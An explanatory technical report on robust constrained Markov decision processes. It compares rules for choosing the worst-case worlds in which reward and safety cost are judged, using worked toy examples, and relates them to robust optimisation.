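# Judging safety and performance under different worst-case worlds

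## Rewards, costs and the worst case over a set of possible worlds

A delivery robot that drives on pavements can be slowest on one kind of surface and most likely to hit something on another. Suppose its maker tests it on loose gravel and wet tiles. On gravel, the wheels dig in and the robot manages 6 deliveries an hour, but it moves so slowly that only 1 trip in 10,000 ends in a collision. On wet tiles, it manages 11 deliveries an hour but brakes so badly that 1 trip in 500 ends in a collision. The data sheet lists the worst figure of each kind: at least 6 deliveries an hour and at most 1 collision in 500 trips. Both limits are correct, but neither surface produces both figures, so a customer would be wrong to read them together as a description of a bad day.

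Engineers who optimise under uncertainty, radiotherapy planners and people who test AI systems all report one score for performance and one for safety, each taken from the case where that score is worst. The most exact version of this practice comes from the theory of sequential decisions, which also underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring.

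### Two scores in one world

The basic model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a list of states, a list of actions, and, for every pair of a state and an action, the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. It may use the whole history of past states and actions (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*), but the simplest kind always takes the same action in a given state. A world is one full set of transition probabilities.

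Each step brings a reward *r*, and the usual performance score is the discounted sum of all rewards that the policy π can expect in the world *w*:

$$R(\pi, w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its value, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. The safety score *C*(π, *w*) has the same form, with a cost *c* at each step in place of the reward, so a lower score is better.

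Solving a constrained MDP means finding the policy with the highest reward among those whose cost stays within a limit β. The limit applies to the expected total cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still exceed β on an unlucky run. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) is concerned with both recommender systems and physical systems such as self-driving cars.

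For example, a simplified robot is always in one of three states: rolling, stuck, or just after a collision. Each minute of rolling earns a reward of 1, and each collision has a cost of 1. If the robot gets stuck or hits something, it is rolling again a minute later. Its policy is to keep driving. The sums below use γ = 0.9 and start with the robot rolling.

| Surface | Chance per minute of getting stuck | Chance per minute of a collision | Discounted reward | Discounted cost |
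|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose gravel | 0.50 | 0.01 | 6.9 | 0.06 |
| Wet tiles | 0 | 0.10 | 9.2 | 0.83 |

(If *x* is the total chance of an interruption per minute, the reward is 10/(1 + 0.9*x*). The cost is 0.9 times the chance of a collision times that reward.)

### A set of worlds in place of one

All of this assumes that the transition probabilities are known, but they are usually estimates. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) gave the standard reason for accounting for estimation error, which is that the best policy can be very sensitive to these probabilities and the estimates are far from accurate in many practical problems. A policy that is optimal for the estimated world may do badly in a world quite close to it.

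The robust MDP replaces the single world with an uncertainty set *W*, which holds every world that the evaluator wants to be covered against. The score of a policy becomes its lowest reward anywhere in the set, and the best policy is the one whose lowest reward is highest:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w \in W}\ R(\pi, w)$$

This is often read as a game in which the designer picks a policy, then an opponent, usually called "nature", picks the world in which that policy earns the least reward. Nature is a figure of speech for the minimisation, and the environment need not be hostile.

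How large the set should be is partly a statistical question. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, start from a nominal world, the best single estimate from the data, and admit every world whose probabilities differ from it by no more than a budget ψ. They measure the difference by adding up the absolute changes in probability, and set the budget for each state and action at

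$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\log\frac{S A\, 2^{S}}{\delta}}$$

Here *n* is the number of observed transitions from that state under that action, *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the tolerated chance that the true probabilities lie outside the set. Suppose there are 10 states and 4 actions, and δ = 0.05. With a hundred observations the budget is 0.52, which lets nature move about 26 percentage points of probability from good outcomes to bad ones. With ten thousand observations it can move about 2.6 points. Both sets produce a result called the "worst case", but the first is much harsher than the second.

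The benefit is that if the set has, say, a 95 percent chance of containing the true world, the robust policy has at least a 95 percent chance of achieving at least its worst-case reward over the set. Grand-Clément leaves the short proof as an exercise.

### Rectangularity

A set of possible worlds can be too large to check one by one. With 100 pairs of state and action and two candidate distributions for each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ worlds, or about 10³⁰. Rectangularity is the assumption that makes it feasible to find the worst world for a given policy. In its most common form, each pair has its own list of candidate transition distributions, and every combination of picks from those lists counts as a world in the set. The name comes from geometry, where a rectangle is the set of all points whose two coordinates each lie in their own interval.

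If the same rain makes two junctions on the robot's route slippery, an accurate set would contain two worlds, one with both junctions wet and one with both dry. The rectangular set also contains worlds where only one junction is wet. It even contains worlds where the same tiles are wet if the robot turns left and dry if it goes straight on.

In exchange, the search falls apart into small pieces. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) gives the point in a sentence: the minimisation over whole worlds decomposes into a local one at each pair of state and action. For a policy that takes the action π(*s*) in state *s*, the worst-case value *V* satisfies

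$$V(s) = r(s, \pi(s)) + \gamma \min_{p \in W(s,\pi(s))} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s')$$

where *W*(*s*, π(*s*)) is the list of candidate distributions for that one pair. To solve it, start with any guess for *V*, compute the right-hand side for every state, put the result back in, and repeat. In the example with 100 pairs, one sweep means comparing at most 200 candidates. Each sweep shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so at γ = 0.9 some 44 sweeps make it a hundred times smaller.

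Grand-Clément explains that this works because, once the policy is fixed, nature faces an ordinary MDP with the same states, in which an "action" is the choice of a distribution and the payoff is the negative of the designer's reward. Ordinary MDPs are easy because a policy can choose its action in each state independently of the others, and rectangularity gives nature the same freedom. As a result, the same world is worst for every starting state. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, allow the transition probabilities to change at every step, but note that the worst choice is still constant over time.

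Without some such assumption, even scoring a fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly on all large instances. Grand-Clément presents a proof adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors. A traveller moves between *n* towns on one-way roads and earns 1 on every visit to the home town. Nature sets the probabilities of taking each road, with the extra condition that the probabilities of the roads into each town must also add up to 1. To minimize the reward, nature has to keep the traveller away from home for as long as possible. The extra condition caps the average round trip at *n* steps, and the reward falls to its floor of 1/(1 − γⁿ) exactly when some tour passes through every town once before returning. Computing the worst-case reward would therefore also determine whether such a tour exists, which is the Hamiltonian cycle problem and is known to be NP-hard.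 The difficulty comes from the extra condition, which breaks rectangularity by tying nature's choice in one town to its choices in all the others.

Iyengar (2002), who brought rectangularity into this field from economics, called it "a form of an independence assumption" in *Robust dynamic programming* and warned that such an opponent is not always appropriate. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, note that the assumption can yield overly conservative policies. A world where it rains on only one junction is the sort that could cause this. They also describe weaker versions of the assumption, one of which lets nature choose independently across states but not across the actions within a state.

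### The standard robust constrained problem

Put the constraint and the uncertainty set together and the result is the robust constrained MDP:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w \in W} R(\pi, w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{w' \in W} C(\pi, w') \le \beta$$

The goal is to find the policy whose lowest reward across the set of worlds is highest, among the policies whose cost stays within the limit in every one of those worlds. Wang and colleagues point out that such a policy is guaranteed to respect the limit and earn at least that lowest reward, whichever world in the set turns out to be the real one.

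The formula has two inner searches, and the prime on the second *w* shows that they can pick different worlds. Both use the same policy and uncertainty set, but the first ranks the worlds by reward alone and the second by cost alone. For the stripped-down robot, the first search picks gravel, with a reward of 6.9, and the second picks wet tiles, with a cost of 0.83. The formula therefore scores the robot at 6.9 and 0.83, although its reward on wet tiles would have been 9.2 and its cost on gravel would have been 0.06.

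The worst cases for reward and safety can differ even when the set of possible worlds is rectangular. Rectangularity only means that the worst distribution in each state can be chosen independently of the other states. In the robot model, only one state has any uncertainty, so the set is rectangular by default, but the distribution that hurts reward most in that state is not the one that hurts safety most.

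Two groups arrived at this formulation separately in October 2020. Russel and colleagues, at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, proposed merging the theories of constrained and robust MDPs, largely so that a policy trained in a simulator would keep its safety guarantee on a real machine. They tested the idea on an inventory management problem. Mankowitz and colleagues, at DeepMind, wrote the problem almost exactly as it stands above and tested it on simulated bodies, including a pole balanced on a cart and a walking figure, changing the pole's mass or the figure's thigh length after training. Their method keeps two running estimates, one updated with the distribution that is worst for reward and the other with the distribution that is worst for cost, and combines them only afterwards. In 2022, Wang and colleagues gave a more careful treatment of how to train such a policy, which is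 NP-hard even for rectangular sets. Some authors minimise two costs and others require a "utility" to stay above a threshold, but a change of sign converts one form into the other.

In deriving their training rule, Russel and colleagues wrote down a different worst-case distribution for each score, but remarked that the two costs "are coupled together in reality", because a real system follows one trajectory and collects both scores along it. They proposed to pick one of the two distributions and compute both scores with it, which is a different way of choosing the worlds. Wang and colleagues make the same point in terms of sums. In a single world, the reward score minus a weight λ times the cost score is the discounted score of a system that receives *r* − λ*c* at every step. Over a set of worlds this generally fails, because the worst-case worlds for the two scores are "not necessarily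 the same".

Later papers treat the mismatch as a plain feature of the problem. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) states that the worst-case transition probabilities differ between reward and utility, and gives each its own symbol. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two worlds in which, for both policies compared, the objective is worst in the first world and the constraint is worst in the second. Both papers present the mismatch mainly as an obstacle to optimisation, because it breaks proofs and algorithms that work when there is only one world.

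If no world in the set produces both a reward of 6.9 and a cost of 0.83, whether the pair is useful depends on the decision. A city that has set a ceiling on collisions only needs to know whether 0.83 is below it. An operator who wants to know whether the deliveries will pay for the damage needs a reward and a cost that can occur in the same world.

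## Four ways to choose the worlds in which reward and cost are judged

The city and the operator want different pairs of figures for the same robot, so someone has to decide which world to use for the reward and which for the cost. Papers on robust constrained MDPs do this in at least four ways, and some papers use more than one. They usually give a formula without a name, so this report uses its own names: separate worst cases, shared worst case, borrowed worst case and split sets.

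Gravel and wet tiles are too few surfaces to distinguish the four ways. The table adds dry pavement, which is the nominal world, and wet gravel, where the robot often gets stuck and often collides. The policy, discount factor and formulas are the same as before.

| Surface | Chance per minute of getting stuck | Chance per minute of a collision | Discounted reward | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
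| Dry pavement | 0 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.09 |
| Loose gravel | 0.50 | 0.01 | 6.9 | 0.06 |
| Wet gravel | 0.40 | 0.08 | 7.0 | 0.50 |
| Wet tiles | 0 | 0.10 | 9.2 | 0.83 |

### The definitions

Separate worst cases are the rule in the standard problem. The evaluator searches the whole set *W* twice, once for each score, and reports

$$\Big(\min_{w \in W} R(\pi, w),\ \ \max_{w' \in W} C(\pi, w')\Big)$$

For the robot this is still (6.9, 0.83), since the two new surfaces make no difference.

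A shared worst case takes only one search. The evaluator fixes a trade-off weight λ, which is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of cost, finds the world with the lowest combined score, and reads both scores there:

$$w_\lambda = \arg\min_{w \in W}\,\big[R(\pi, w) - \lambda\, C(\pi, w)\big], \qquad \big(R(\pi, w_\lambda),\ C(\pi, w_\lambda)\big)$$

"Arg min" means the world where the minimum occurs, not the minimum itself. At λ = 2, the combined scores are 9.7 on dry pavement, 6.7 on loose gravel, 6.0 on wet gravel and 7.5 on wet tiles. Wet gravel has the lowest score, so the pair is (7.0, 0.50). Neither of the two separate searches would select wet gravel, because it has neither the lowest reward nor the highest cost. It is the shared worst case for every weight between about 0.3 and 6.8, with loose gravel taking its place below that range and wet tiles above it.

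With a borrowed worst case, the evaluator finds the world that is worst for one score and reads the other score there too. If reward comes first, the rule is

$$w_R = \arg\min_{w \in W} R(\pi, w), \qquad \big(R(\pi, w_R),\ C(\pi, w_R)\big)$$

which gives (6.9, 0.06), both from loose gravel. If cost comes first, both scores come from wet tiles and the pair is (9.2, 0.83).

Split sets give each score an uncertainty set of its own, *W*<sub>R</sub> for reward and *W*<sub>C</sub> for cost:

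$$\Big(\min_{w \in W_R} R(\pi, w),\ \ \max_{w' \in W_C} C(\pi, w')\Big)$$

If *W*<sub>R</sub> contains only dry pavement and *W*<sub>C</sub> contains all four surfaces, the robot gets (9.9, 0.83).

These pairs come with different guarantees. Under separate worst cases, both figures are limits that hold in every world of the set. Split sets also give two limits, but each holds only over its own set. A borrowed worst case guarantees only that the robot's reward never falls below 6.9, since 0.06 is just its cost on loose gravel. Under a shared worst case, the reward can still fall to 6.9 and the cost can still rise to 0.83, so neither figure is a limit on its own, but the combined score never falls below 6.0.

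However, the shared and borrowed pairs always describe a world in the set, unlike the pair (6.9, 0.83). The choice of rule can also decide whether the robot passes. With a cost limit of 0.1, it passes only under the borrowed rule that uses the cost on loose gravel.

### Who uses which rule

Wang and colleagues use separate worst cases, as do Mankowitz and colleagues in their main formulation and most of the later theory.

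Bossens (2023) uses the borrowed rule to define the problem in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The problem is to find the world with the lowest reward, then maximise the reward in that world while keeping the cost there within the limit. Bossens adds that the world could instead be the one with the highest cost, and attributes the formulation to Russel and colleagues.

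The problem Russel and colleagues stated in 2020, however, has separate worst cases for reward and cost. They use the borrowed rule only in their training method, which keeps the worst-case distribution for whichever score matters more. Their algorithm simulates one run at a time and adds up both scores along it. Bossens's formula is therefore a fair description of the algorithm, but not of the problem it was meant to solve. The difference matters to anyone relying on the guarantee, because a policy can meet the cost limit in the world with the lowest reward and exceed it in another world in the set.

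*Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by much the same group, mixes three rules. It again states the problem with separate worst cases. An appendix calls the two worst-case worlds "distinct, independent" but then keeps only one. It suggests choosing that world by priority, or taking whichever gives the higher objective value while satisfying the constraint, which is an odd choice for a worst-case method. The main algorithm uses the world that is worst for reward, so its worst case is borrowed. The paper also derives a recursive equation for a policy's value under a shared worst case, in which the opponent minimises reward and safety combined, and a second algorithm in the appendix uses this equation.

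Bossens adopted the shared rule deliberately. The objection to borrowing was that it protects the policy's reward or its cost, but not the combination that training actually maximises. That combination is the Lagrangian, which is the reward minus λ times the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit:

$$R(\pi, w) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi, w) - \beta\big)$$

The term λβ is the same in every world, so the world that minimises the Lagrangian also minimises *R* − λ*C*.

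The change affects where the opponent moves probability at each step. Suppose an action can lead to two states. From one, the policy can expect a future reward of 5 and no cost. From the other, it can expect a reward of 7 and a cost of 2. An opponent that looks only at reward makes the first state more likely, because 5 is less than 7. With λ = 2 the combined values are 5 and 3, so an opponent that minimises the Lagrangian makes the second state more likely. (Bossens also compared the rules in experiments, with mixed results.)

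The shared rule also has a technical advantage. It uses one world for both scores, so for a fixed λ they again combine into a single reward, and finding the worst world is an ordinary robust MDP problem. If the set of worlds is rectangular, the state-by-state recursion works as it does without a constraint.

Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, continue in this direction, using one opponent against the whole Lagrangian. They list the 2024 method of Sun and colleagues as solving separate inner problems for value and constraint, so researchers in the field know the distinction even though they have no agreed names for it.

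Their formula, however, is equivalent to the standard problem with separate worst cases, because the opponent chooses λ as well as the world, and λ has no upper limit. If a policy exceeds the cost limit in even one world, the opponent can pick that world and lower the score without bound by raising λ. If the policy stays within the limit in every world, the opponent can do no better than set λ to zero and pick the world with the lowest reward. The best policy is therefore the one with the highest worst-case reward among those that stay within the limit in every world, as in the standard problem. Reward and cost share a worst case only when λ is fixed before the opponent chooses a world. This happens inside their algorithm, which holds the current λ fixed while it updates the opponent.

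Mankowitz and colleagues use split sets alongside their main formulation. In one variant, the reward comes from a single model, while the cost must stay within its limit across the whole uncertainty set. They recommend this variant where changes in the environment are likely to affect the constraint much more than the reward. They also ran the opposite combination, with a worst-case reward and a constraint that ignores the uncertainty, and another variant in which the reward is averaged over the set. Tests of AI systems often use a split that measures performance without an attacker and safety with one.

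### "Double pessimism" means something else

In offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try anything new, "double pessimism" already refers to pessimism about two kinds of uncertainty in a single score. Blanchet, Lu and colleagues use it this way in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The phrase could also seem to describe separate worst cases, which are pessimistic once about reward and once about cost.

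One source of uncertainty is thin data. The record comes from some training world, and a limited record leaves a whole range of candidates for what that world was. The other is that the world where the system will run may differ from the training world, however well the data describe it. Their score takes the minimum over both:

$$\min_{v \in \hat{W}}\ \ \min_{w \in \Phi(v)} R(\pi, w)$$

Here *Ŵ* is the set of training worlds that fit the data, and Φ(*v*) is the set of worlds close enough to *v* that the system might meet them in use.

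Suppose that test runs put the robot's chance of getting stuck on gravel between 0.40 and 0.45 per minute, and a customer's gravel could add up to 0.05. The doubly pessimistic evaluator uses 0.50. Taking the two minima is equivalent to taking one minimum over a larger set of worlds, so the reward comes from a single world. This evaluator has no cost to judge, so a mismatch between reward and cost cannot arise.

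Blanchet and colleagues prove that, with both kinds of caution, the policy's shortfall from the best robust policy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of recorded runs. The main condition is that the recorded runs cover the situations the best robust policy would meet, including in the perturbed worlds. An evaluator could apply both kinds of caution to a safety score, but would still have to decide whether reward and cost may come from different worlds.

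### A machine that works or undergoes checks

In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a two-state problem to show that a common way of training such policies rests on an assumption that can fail. The problem is small enough to solve by hand under every rule. Its states have no names, but one can think of them as a machine that is either working or undergoing a safety check.

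Each step of work earns a reward of 1, and each step of checking earns a safety credit of 1. After a check, the machine always goes back to work. While the machine is working, the policy picks action *a*<sub>1</sub> with probability *x* and action *a*<sub>0</sub> otherwise. Action *a*<sub>0</sub> always keeps it working. Action *a*<sub>1</sub> keeps it working with probability *p* and otherwise sends it for a check. The true value of *p* is unknown. Each value between 0.25 and 0.75 is a possible world, and the nominal value is 0.5.

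The discount factor is 0.5 and the machine starts at work. During a working step, the chance of going for a check is *q* = *x*(1 − *p*). The discounted total of work, *M*, therefore satisfies

$$M = 1 + 0.5\,(1-q)\,M + 0.25\,q\,M$$

The 1 is for the current step. With probability 1 − *q* the machine is still working at the next step, where everything counts for half. With probability *q* it spends a step on a check and is back at work one step later, where everything counts for a quarter. Solving for *M* gives

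$$M = \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.25\,x\,(1-p)}$$

Every step earns one credit, for either work or checking, and 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so the checking total is always 2 − *M*. The worst world for work is therefore the best one for checking. The machine gets more done and undergoes fewer checks at *p* = 0.75 than at *p* = 0.25.

Suppose that the checking total must be at least 0.2, a tenth of the overall total. (The safety score here is a credit with a floor. Reversing its sign and setting β to −0.2 turns it into a cost with a limit.) In their own numerical demonstration, Ma and colleagues require a checking total of 1, which no policy can reach. Even if the policy always picks *a*<sub>1</sub>, the total is 2/9, or about 0.22, in the worst world and 6/11, or about 0.55, in the best. This is easy to see with two states, but Kitamura and colleagues proved in 2026 that deciding whether any policy satisfies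 the constraints is NP-hard in general, even if the set of worlds is rectangular.

A checking total of 0.2 means *M* = 1.8, which requires *q* = 2/9. Under separate worst cases, the requirement must hold where checks are rarest, at *p* = 0.75. There *q* is *x*/4, so *x* must be at least 8/9. A higher *x* only reduces the work, so 8/9 is the best choice. This policy's work total is lowest at *p* = 0.25, where *q* = 2/3 and *M* = 1.5. The evaluator reports 1.5 for work and 0.2 for checking.

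These figures add up to 1.7, but the two totals add up to 2 in every possible world. The real pairs for this policy are (1.5, 0.5) at *p* = 0.25 and (1.8, 0.2) at *p* = 0.75. If the machine does as little work as the report allows, it also gets two and a half times the required checking.

The evaluator can instead borrow the world that is worst for work and read both scores there. At *p* = 0.25, *q* is 3*x*/4, so *x* = 8/27 is enough to bring the checking total to 0.2. The policy picks *a*<sub>1</sub> a third as often as before, and the evaluator reports (1.8, 0.2). This looks better than (1.5, 0.2), and both scores hold in a world that could exist. But if *p* is 0.75, *q* is only 2/27 and the checking total is 1/14 (about 0.07), roughly a third of the required 0.2.

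Under each rule, the chosen policy is the one with the most reported work among those whose reported checking total is at least 0.2. The table's last two columns give the lowest totals that policy can actually produce for any *p* between 0.25 and 0.75.

| Rule | *x* | Reported work | Reported checking | Lowest work | Lowest checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate worst cases | 8/9 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
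| Borrowed from the world worst for work | 8/27 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.07 |
| Borrowed from the world worst for checking | 8/9 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Split: work at *p* = 0.5, checking over the whole range | 8/9 | 1.64 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Split: work over the whole range, checking at *p* = 0.5 | 4/9 | 1.71 | 0.2 | 1.71 | 0.11 |
| Shared, λ = 0.5 | 8/27 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.07 |
| Shared, λ = 2 | 8/9 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

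Four of the rules give (1.8, 0.2), but for two different policies, one of which is unsafe at *p* = 0.75, so a reader who sees only the pair cannot tell which policy it belongs to. Four rules also choose the same policy, *x* = 8/9, but give its work as 1.5, 1.64 or 1.8. In this machine, the choice of policy depends only on the world used for the checking total. The world used for work changes only the reported figure, because a lower *x* means more work whatever *p* is. In larger problems, where the ranking of policies by work can differ between worlds, the world used for work could also change the choice.

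The shared rule behaves oddly here because the two totals always add up to 2. Both scores are credits, so the combined score is work plus λ times checking, or 2λ + (1 − λ)*M*. If λ is below 1, the worst world is the one with the least work, and the shared rule gives the same answer as borrowing from that world. If λ is above 1, the worst world is the one with the least checking. If λ equals 1, every world ties and the rule picks no pair. The robot on wet gravel better shows what a shared worst case usually adds, because the worst world for the combined score there is not the worst for either score alone.

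A fixed weight also cannot replace the requirement. If the designer drops the floor of 0.2 and only maximises the lowest combined score, the best policy is *x* = 0 (no checks) for any λ below 1 and *x* = 1 (the most checking possible) for any λ above 1. At λ = 1 all policies score 2, so no fixed weight singles out *x* = 8/9.

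## When it makes sense to judge the two scores in different worlds

Under separate worst cases, the machine's evaluator reported 1.5 for work and 0.2 for checking, although the two totals add up to 2 whatever *p* is. The figures are valid as guarantees, because the machine never does less work or checking than they state. Split sets need a different defence. A safety limit exists for bad conditions, while performance may matter mostly in ordinary ones.

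### Two promises about every world

Suppose a customer will accept the robot only if, on every surface, its reward is at least *t* and its cost is at most *b*. The evaluator can check the two halves of this requirement one at a time:

$$\forall w \in W:\ \big(R(\pi,w) \ge t \ \text{ and }\ C(\pi,w) \le b\big) \iff \big(\forall w \in W:\ R(\pi,w) \ge t\big)\ \text{ and }\ \big(\forall w \in W:\ C(\pi,w) \le b\big)$$

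The sign ∀ means "for all". Both conditions hold together on every surface exactly when the first holds on every surface and the second holds on every surface. Separate worst cases test the right-hand side exactly, because the reward is at least *t* everywhere if and only if the lowest reward is at least *t*. Up to rounding, the robot meets a contract if and only if the reward floor is at most 6.9 and the cost ceiling is at least 0.83.

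This reasoning holds only when the customer requires both a high enough reward and a low enough cost. Suppose the customer instead wants, on every surface, either a reward of at least 9 or a cost of at most 0.6. The robot qualifies because it meets the reward target on dry pavement and wet tiles and the cost target on both kinds of gravel. Separate tests would fail it on both counts, since its lowest reward is 6.9 and its highest cost is 0.83. More generally, Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015) warn in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* that treating constraints one at a time is overly conservative when at least *K* out of *N* must hold in every world but which ones hold may vary. They did not see how to model such a requirement correctly.

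Using the same set for both tests also helps. If *W* has a 95 percent chance of containing the true world, there is at least a 95 percent chance that both guarantees hold. An evaluator who built a separate 95 percent set for each score could be sure of only a 90 percent chance that both hold.

### Why a hard limit removes the choice

With a hard limit, separate and shared worst cases lead to the same policy. To see this, give each world a single score, which is the reward if the policy respects the limit there and minus infinity if it does not:

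$$h(\pi,w) = \begin{cases} R(\pi,w) & \text{if } C(\pi,w) \le \beta \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proof takes three lines, assuming that at least one policy respects the limit everywhere:

1. If a policy exceeds the limit in any world, its lowest *h* is minus infinity.
2. If a policy respects the limit in every world, *h* equals *R* everywhere, so its lowest *h* is its lowest reward.
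3. The policy with the highest worst-case *h* is therefore the one with the highest worst-case reward among those that respect the limit everywhere, which is the solution to the standard problem.

Here nature picks one world for both scores, but the designer still gets the same policy as with two separate searches. In Bossens and Nitanda's formula, the unlimited λ serves the same purpose as minus infinity.

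The two rules can still give different pairs of scores. With a limit of 1, the robot passes on all four surfaces and its lowest *h* is 6.9, on loose gravel. Taking both scores from loose gravel gives (6.9, 0.06), while taking each score from its own worst surface gives (6.9, 0.83). With a limit of 0.6, the robot's score on wet tiles is minus infinity and it fails under either rule. If each collision has a finite penalty instead, the rules are no longer equivalent and can prefer different policies.

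No surface produces both 6.9 and 0.83, but two bounds can both be correct even if no single case reaches both. For example, a railway might promise that a journey takes at most three hours and costs at most £60. If the slow trains are always the cheap ones, no passenger ever pays £60 for a three-hour journey, and the railway has kept both promises. Each of the robot's limits is also as tight as it can be on its own, because some surface reaches it.

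### One constraint at a time

Robust optimisation uses the same logic. In its basic form, the decision is a list of numbers, such as quantities to order, and the constraints on those numbers contain uncertain data. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* deals with hard constraints, which must hold for all data in the uncertainty set. One of its examples is a chemical plant that breaks raw materials into components and then recombines them. The plant cannot use more of a component than it gets from the raw materials, however uncertain that amount is.

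The uncertainty set can often be enlarged without changing the problem. The projection of the set onto a constraint consists of every value that the constraint's own data can take anywhere in the set. The enlarged set contains every combination of values from these projections, including combinations that the original set ruled out. The same fixed decisions satisfy all the constraints under either set.

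Gorissen and colleagues illustrate this with two constraints, *x*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>1</sub> ≤ 0 and *x*<sub>2</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 0. The uncertain numbers *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are never negative and add up to at most 1, so the possible pairs form a triangle. Each number can reach 1 on its own, so *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> must both be −1 or lower. Replacing the triangle with the full square lets both numbers equal 1 at once, but *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> still only have to be −1 or lower.

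Using separate worst cases for reward and cost replaces the robot's four surfaces with sixteen pairs, where the reward comes from one surface and the cost from the other. Twelve of these pairs are fictitious because they combine two different surfaces, but a robot that passes on all four real surfaces also passes on every pair.

Sometimes the worst cases for both scores occur in the same possible world. Suppose the fee per delivery affects only the robot's income, brake wear affects only its collisions, and the two are unrelated. Then the lowest fee and the worst brakes can occur together, so judging each score in its own worst case gives the same result as judging both in that world. This kind of uncertainty is called constraint-wise, which means that each constraint has its own data and every combination is possible.

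The replacement works between constraints but not inside one. Suppose two repair vans wait along a road that runs from −1 to 1, and both must drive to a fault at an unknown point ζ. The total distance they drive may not exceed 2:

$$|x_1 - \zeta| + |x_2 - \zeta| \le 2 \quad \text{for every } \zeta \text{ between } -1 \text{ and } 1$$

With one van at each end, the total is exactly 2 wherever the fault is. But if the planner adds up a separate worst case for each van, each might have to drive the whole road, and the total is 4. Only one arrangement passes this stricter test, with both vans in the middle. The constraint comes from Gorissen and colleagues, but the van illustration does not. Their rule is to avoid splitting the uncertainty in one constraint over several constraints unless the parts share no uncertain data.

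### Decisions that react to the world

The enlargement can do real damage when a decision comes after some of the uncertainty has been resolved. Suppose a pump must supply exactly the amount of water *w* that a boiler draws, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Written as two inequalities, the requirement is

$$y \ge w \quad \text{and} \quad y \le w$$

If the operator sees *w* before setting the pump, the answer is *y* = *w*. If we enlarge the set as before, so that each inequality has its own copy of *w*, the first copy can be 1 and the second 0. Then no *y* works, even if the operator sees both copies in advance, because *y* would have to be at least 1 and at most 0.

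| | One *w* for both inequalities | A separate copy of *w* for each |
|---|---|---|
| Pump set in advance | Impossible | Impossible |
| Pump set after seeing *w* | *y* = *w* works | Impossible |

The top row agrees with the earlier result because the enlargement makes no difference to a fixed decision. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2007), in *Selected topics in robust convex optimization*, distinguish "here and now" decisions from "wait and see" ones and warn that the theory for fixed decisions can be too conservative when some decisions can wait. The best reaction to the observed data is usually far too hard to compute, so they restrict the reaction to a simple formula, such as a fixed amount plus a multiple of the data.

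*The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Na and colleagues, 2023) gives a shipping example. Two sources supply two stores through two intermediate centres, one of which can serve both stores. Moving a unit costs 100 from a source to a centre and 200 from a centre to a store. Each store needs between 0 and 1 units. The planner must order shipments to the centres in advance, but may be able to wait until demand is known before shipping to the stores. The table shows the lowest worst-case cost.

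| What links the two stores' demand | Everything fixed in advance | Shipments to stores can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 600 |
| Total demand is at most 1.5 | 600 | 450 |
| Store 2 needs 0.5 to 0.75 more than store 1 | 450 | 450 |

In the middle row, each store might still need a full unit, so a fixed plan has to send one to each and costs 600. If the planner can wait, 1.5 units at the centres are enough, because the shared centre sends its goods to whichever store needs them. In the bottom row, store 1 can never need more than 0.5. Here the link rules out some values of a single constraint, so it helps even a fixed plan.

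Waiting gains nothing in the top row. Marandi and den Hertog (2015), in *When are static and adjustable robust optimization with constraint-wise uncertainty equivalent?*, proved that this holds more generally under certain conditions. Their simplest theorem assumes constraint-wise uncertainty, a closed, bounded set, and constraints in which the reacting decision and the uncertain data are never multiplied together. Each constraint has data values that make it hardest to satisfy. Since every combination is possible, some world contains all of these values at once. A planner who can wait still needs an answer for that world, and the same answer satisfies the constraints in every other world, so fixing it in advance is just as good in the worst case. Reacting can still help on average. If constraints share only some of the uncertainty, then under similar conditions there is a best reaction that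 depends only on the shared part.

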